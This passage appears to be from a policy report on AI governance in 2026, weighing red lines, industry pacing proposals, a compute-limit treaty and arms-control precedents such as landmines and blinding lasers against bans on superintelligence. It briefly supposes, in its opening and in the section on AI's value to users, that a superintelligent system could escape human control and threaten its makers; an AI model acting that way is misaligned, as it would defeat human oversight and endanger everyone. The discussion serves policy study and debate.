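Their framework assumes that the danger comes from a person misusing the system. With superintelligence, the main fear is that the system itself will escape control, and checking users' identities would not prevent that. This is the best reason for treating superintelligence differently from software that predicts poisons. But it is still hard to restrict superintelligence without also restricting useful research. MIRI's limit on computing power would stop a training run because of its size, whether it was meant to understand proteins or to produce superintelligence,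 unless officials granted an exception. Agents are easier to restrict selectively, since developers can often remove the dangerous freedom to act and keep the useful ability.

### Pacing and prohibition in 2026

In September 2025 campaigners asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has more than 300 prominent signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A red line would completely prohibit either a use of AI or a behaviour of AI systems. The campaigners' examples include letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and releasing AI agents that could disrupt vital infrastructure. They do not endorse a particular list of red lines, which helped them attract signatures but left governments with the hardest task, deciding what to prohibit.

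Governments had not agreed on such red lines by late November 2026 and were very unlikely to do so by the deadline. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within another year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Some narrower commitments exist; for example, the United States and China have agreed in principle to keep AI from controlling nuclear launches.

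Most of the proposals with powerful supporters in 2026 concerned pacing or oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to having the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also expressed support. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes Amodei, Altman and Musk as calling for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead.

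Amodei's proposal differs in kind from the October statement's demand, because it has no condition under which companies must stop. Suppose superintelligence is four years away at the present speed, and safety researchers need six years. Halving the speed would give them eight, which is enough. If they need twenty, halving the speed would only postpone the same risk by four years. Slowing development is a good policy if the safety problem is fairly easy, or if people use the extra time to agree on stricter rules. Someone who thinks that no known method makes the risk acceptable needs a ban that lasts until such a method is found.

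Companies also have selfish reasons to prefer pacing. The leaders could spend less to stay ahead, and competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down unless governments help. Amodei may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want outsiders to help set the pace.

On 21 September, the 22 political leaders made their own proposal, asking for mandatory safety tests before companies release advanced models. They also asked governments to explore a UN institution that would bring countries together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. As the Hindustan Times notes, the statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22. An agreement to meet and talk would not be a prohibition, but the plan could become one if governments agreed in advance to halt development at a threshold.

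President Donald Trump rejected even pacing AI development. In mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios, and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" the technology. That same day, he and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation. An auditor might find that a company was taking a reckless risk, but none of these three measures would require the company to slow down or stop, and no court could enforce them.

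## How far the precedents apply to AI

People who want governments to forbid some kinds of AI often point to technologies that governments already limit. On the website If Anyone Builds It, campaigners for a halt cite uranium, which private companies may not enrich without government oversight. They add that every American state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. Such examples answer only one of several objections to a ban on AI.

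### What an argument from precedent can prove

Europe's ban on plastic cutlery refutes the claim that nobody can limit a useful technology, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every useful technology. But one successful ban does not show that the next will succeed, just as one patient's recovery from a disease does not show how likely the next patient is to survive it.

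Campaigners who cite an earlier ban as evidence that an AI ban would work have to show that AI shares the features of the banned technology that made the ban succeed. They also have to consider bans that failed, such as those on crossbows. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, recount that popes forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139. Before the end of the twelfth century, European armies were using crossbows widely, because a barely trained commoner could kill a knight with one.

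People can draw opposite lessons from the same case. Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the landmine treaty as a model for a complete ban, while *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) proposes regulation modelled on the 1996 rules for how armies may use mines. Scharre and Lamberth call such rules a "miserable failure" because many armies never marked their minefields. Their judgment counts against using the rules as a model, although most of their evidence predates the 1996 revision.

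A precedent also cannot show that a ban would be right. The campaigners on If Anyone Builds It think the United States regulates far too much. They believe its drug regulator kills more people by delaying medicines than it saves by stopping dangerous ones, and that its rules on nuclear power essentially destroyed the industry. If they are right, some of their best evidence that governments can hold back a technology comes from cases where governments were wrong to do so.

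### When bans have held

According to Scharre and Lamberth, a weapons ban's success depends on how much governments want the ban and how practical it is. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can replace them. Gas is also useful, if only because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. But most armies have given it up, partly because they fear the enemy would use it in return.

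A ban is more practical if it clearly defines what is prohibited, armies can obey it in battle, governments can see whether others comply, and only a few countries need to agree. Its legal form matters much less. Governments have broken binding treaties in wartime, while the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying neutron bombs without signing an agreement.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered the successful laser protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied with twelve conditions that favour a successful ban, drawn from her own historical research and that of another legal scholar, Sean Watts. Blinding lasers met most of them, but autonomous weapons clearly met only one, an active campaign. Human Rights Watch had argued that a ban was all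 the more pressing because autonomous weapons might revolutionise warfare. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not make states more likely to agree to one.

These accounts concern weapons. Six conditions drawn from them also make sense for consumer products and laboratory research.

- **A clearly definable object.** "No gas" is easy to understand. Rules that let submarines attack some ships but not others collapsed in wartime.
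- **Visible harm.** Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe how campaigners used photographs of mine victims to put faces to the statistics.
- **Substitutes, or low value to users.** The crossbow had neither.
- **Compliance that others can check.** American and Soviet leaders could limit missiles partly because each side's satellites could watch the other's.
- **Few producers.** In 1607 Japan's rulers ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, and they later paid them whether or not they made guns. They kept gun-making very low for about 250 years without formally outlawing it.
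- **Costs for leaving.** A government is less likely to abandon a rule if it expects retaliation, lost trade or disgrace.

No condition is strictly necessary. Landmines, for example, had many producers, but most of them stopped production. The conditions also come from a few dozen past cases, so they naturally fit those cases well and may fit new ones less well.

| Condition | Landmines | Single-use plastics | Blinding lasers | Mirror bacteria | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
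| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly definable object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Substitutes or low value | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Disputed |
| Compliance that others can check | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Few producers | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
| Costs for leaving | Partly | Yes | Untested | Partly | No ban yet | Only proposed |

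Several of these entries are open to argument.

Landmines only "partly" meet the criterion of low value because most armies had substitutes, but governments near Russia doubt that their own armies do. Leaving the treaty also had modest consequences for the five countries that left in peacetime, which faced protests but no sanctions. An EU government, by contrast, cannot drop the plastics directive without leaving the European Union.

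Blinding lasers had no recorded victims, but Rosert and Sauer point out that everyone can imagine going blind. Militaries in about thirty countries were interested in lasers, though few were close to producing a weapon that targeted eyes. A stockpile of these weapons would be easy to hide, but their use would be hard to conceal because blinded soldiers would fill hospitals.

A finished mirror bacterium is easy to define, but scientists disagree about how many of its parts a laboratory should be allowed to make. Regulators could check some of this work by monitoring purchases of the raw materials. Leaving would mainly hurt American researchers, who could lose their federal funding.

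Autonomy is hard to define because, as Rosert and Sauer explain, it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that an operator may use for one task and not another. The entry is "partly" because government experts now have a working definition. Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic injury. A doctor can recognise a leg lost to a mine, but a bullet wound does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

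Nobody can test in advance whether a system will be superintelligent, so MIRI's draft treaty limits computing power. Inspectors could check large training runs more easily than they could check research. Only a few companies and two leading countries are close to the frontier, which makes an agreement easier. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties when only their two governments had to agree, but some broke down once other countries mattered. For instance, the United States left the treaty on missile defences because it was worried about North Korea and Iran.

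Counting how many conditions are met would be misleading, because some matter more than others. Crootof, Watts, and Scharre and Lamberth all rank a weapon's usefulness at or near the top of the conditions.

### AI is general-purpose, but so is plastic

Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. An army that promised to use "no AI" would be like an army in 1890 that promised to use no industrial technology. It would be unclear what the promise covered, including whether the army could still move troops by civilian railway.

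But governments of that period did restrict particular industrial weapons, such as exploding bullets, without giving up chemistry or steel. Plastic is general-purpose too, and European lawmakers limited it product by product. They took the same approach to AI in Article 5 of the AI Act. Scharre and Lamberth add that rules on submarines and bombers failed because armed forces found them impractical in war, not because nobody could define a submarine or because civilians also flew aeroplanes.

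This argument supports bans on particular uses of AI, but it is weaker support for a ban on superintelligence, where the danger comes from the system's generality. A law can ban some plastic products and allow others, but a model trained to write software may also turn out to be good at breaking into computers, and no list of products would separate the two abilities.

Arms negotiators have dealt with a similar problem by limiting something they could measure. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. They gave up some conventional missiles, but a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. A limit on computing power would likewise stop some harmless training runs, but inspectors can check a run's size more easily than its purpose.

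However, technical limits can become outdated. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that pre-emptive bans work better when they focus on a weapon's intended effect, as the laser protocol does. A fixed number of calculations is the kind of technical detail they warn about. To try to solve this problem, the draft treaty also limits research into more efficient training, which makes the ban much broader.

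### Software is easy to copy, but chips are hard to make

An inspector can count mines in a warehouse but cannot tell from the outside whether a drone picks its own targets. Even if a government let her examine the software, it could install a forbidden version after she left. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a government could update a whole fleet far faster than it could build new missiles. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also describe AI as difficult to control, but suggest steps governments could take now to make later agreements more likely.

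One way round the problem is to ban something visible. Governments worried about swarms of drones that hunt people could forbid all small armed drones, including those with human pilots. Such a rule would be easier to check, but armies would be less likely to accept it because many of them now rely on these drones.

Superintelligence is easier to control in one respect, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make. In 2020 the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American equipment in the factories that made them.

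The history of nuclear weapons is somewhat encouraging. When governments agreed on the non-proliferation treaty, many observers expected 25 to 30 countries to have the bomb within a few decades, but only nine have it today. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of that success to the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon. They contrast the treaty with an agreement to limit the spread of missile technology, which has become less effective as more countries have learned to make drones.

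It is unclear whether controls on AI would hold. More efficient training reduces the number of chips a developer needs, and export controls give excluded countries a reason to build their own chip industries. Chip controls also have to work before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a thief could then copy the model file and run it with much less computing power than training required.

### AI is worth more to its users

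Some governments left the landmine treaty when they decided that mines might be valuable after all. This is a bad sign for limits on AI, which armies and companies value far more highly. Finland plans to spend 100 million euros on one million mines, or 100 euros each, according to *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026). If a government will leave a treaty for a weapon that cheap and simple, other governments may well break a treaty for a technology they think could decide a war.

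In an article for Mondaq, the lawyer John Weaver argues that people who give up a useful technology lose ground to those who keep it. He imagines shops that refused to sell online and lost their customers to Amazon. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies, including AI, but cannot limit their development.

The counterargument is that a technology's value depends partly on what people believe about it. Armies came to see poison gas as not worth using, even though it works. Superintelligence might also be worth nothing to the winner of the race. If Anyone Builds It argues that nobody can use the power of a system that has killed everyone. An AI system that escaped control would threaten its makers along with everyone else, whereas a landmine does not threaten the capital of the country that lays it.

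If governments believed that, they would have little reason to cheat, but many do not currently believe it. Whether superintelligence meets the condition of low value therefore depends on evidence about the danger, and earlier bans cannot provide that evidence.

The argument also does not apply to most other AI. Autonomous drones and surveillance software are highly valuable to the governments that own them and do not threaten to kill everyone. Campaigners against them have to point to substitutes, such as drones with human pilots, or raise moral objections strong enough to outweigh that value.

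### A ban that cannot afford a violation

Scharre and Lamberth observe that few arms agreements are free of violations. Bashar al-Assad used poison gas against his own people in Syria, but most other governments still did without such weapons. Ukraine has broken the landmine treaty, but Human Rights Watch reports that nearly all the other members have no stockpiles. People can also learn from violations. California's lawmakers closed the loophole that allowed thick plastic bags after they saw shoppers throwing them away.

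If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents say, a long record of mostly successful bans is not reassuring, because a single violation could kill everyone. Nobody would be left to close the loophole or retaliate, so threats of retaliation would have to deter violators beforehand. Campaigners also warn that there may be no "warning shots", meaning smaller disasters that alert people in time.

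One answer is that a ban can include a safety margin, though the margin shrinks as training methods improve. The draft treaty sets its limit so low that a company slightly over it would probably not have built a superintelligence, and inspectors would have a chance to catch the company before it went much further.

Another answer is that an imperfect ban can still reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose that without a ban there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds a fatal system, and that a ban cuts this to 1%. The chance of getting through 20 years safely is then:

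- without the ban, 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%;
- with the ban, 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%.

On these invented numbers, the ban is clearly worth having, but it mainly gives researchers more time to find a safe method. They would need to use that time, because even a 1% yearly risk adds up.

Sceptics can reply that superintelligence is probably much less dangerous than this. If so, people could recover from a violation, as they have from violations of other bans, but they would also have less reason to impose the ban. The earlier cases are a better guide to a ban on superintelligence if the danger is moderate than if it is extreme.

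### Did armies give up mines because of the norm?

The landmine treaty is useful to AI campaigners mainly if it changed what governments did. Weaver suspects it changed little. He thinks countries stopped using mines because their military needs had changed. He cites a 2010 report that the United States, which never joined the treaty, had not used mines since 1991, six years before the treaty existed. American engineers had also developed explosives that soldiers set off remotely, which the treaty allows. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many governments may have felt they were giving up weapons "they weren't using anyway". The five recent withdrawals fit this explanation, since all five countries left when they felt more threatened.

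Rosert and Sauer give the norm more weight. They cite research by Adam Bower on the treaty's "social power", which leads even countries outside it to comply. They also report that before the campaign, people generally regarded mines as effective and indispensable. Campaigners challenged that belief with studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcomes of wars. If those studies persuaded generals, the campaign itself partly caused the fall in "need", and the two explanations are compatible.

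Military need also does not explain some decisions. Lebanon joined the treaty during an armed conflict, and Latvia's government left it although its armed forces had earlier advised against leaving.

Ukraine is a harder test because it has had an obvious use for mines since fighting began in 2014 and still held a stockpile. Scharre and Lamberth quote a June 2022 Human Rights Watch report that found no credible information that Ukrainian government forces had used antipersonnel mines since 2014. If need alone decided the matter, Ukraine would probably have used them much sooner. But the norm did not last, and Ukraine has since used mines it acquired and made during the war.

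Other evidence could separate the two explanations more clearly.

- **When armies bought substitutes.** If they switched to remotely triggered explosives before the campaign began, the switch had little to do with the norm. If they switched afterwards and paid more for the same protection, they were probably paying to comply.
- **What officials said in private.** Records of generals asking for mines and ministers refusing because of the treaty would support the norm. War plans that had already dropped mines by 1990 would support need.
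- **How similar countries behaved.** Researchers could compare members and non-members that faced equal threats, as they compared American towns with and without bag rules. Norway borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, but its border is short and remote, so it is an imperfect match for Finland.
- **What non-members did.** If countries outside the treaty used fewer mines after 1997 even though their enemies were as dangerous as before, that would be evidence of the norm's wider influence.

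The present evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which most governments gave up landmines easily because they had little need for them, and the norm against mines made others hold back longer than they otherwise would have. A norm against an AI capability might work the same way. It could restrain governments that see a modest advantage in the capability and delay those that see a larger one, but the history of landmines gives little reason to think it would stop a government convinced that its survival was at stake.
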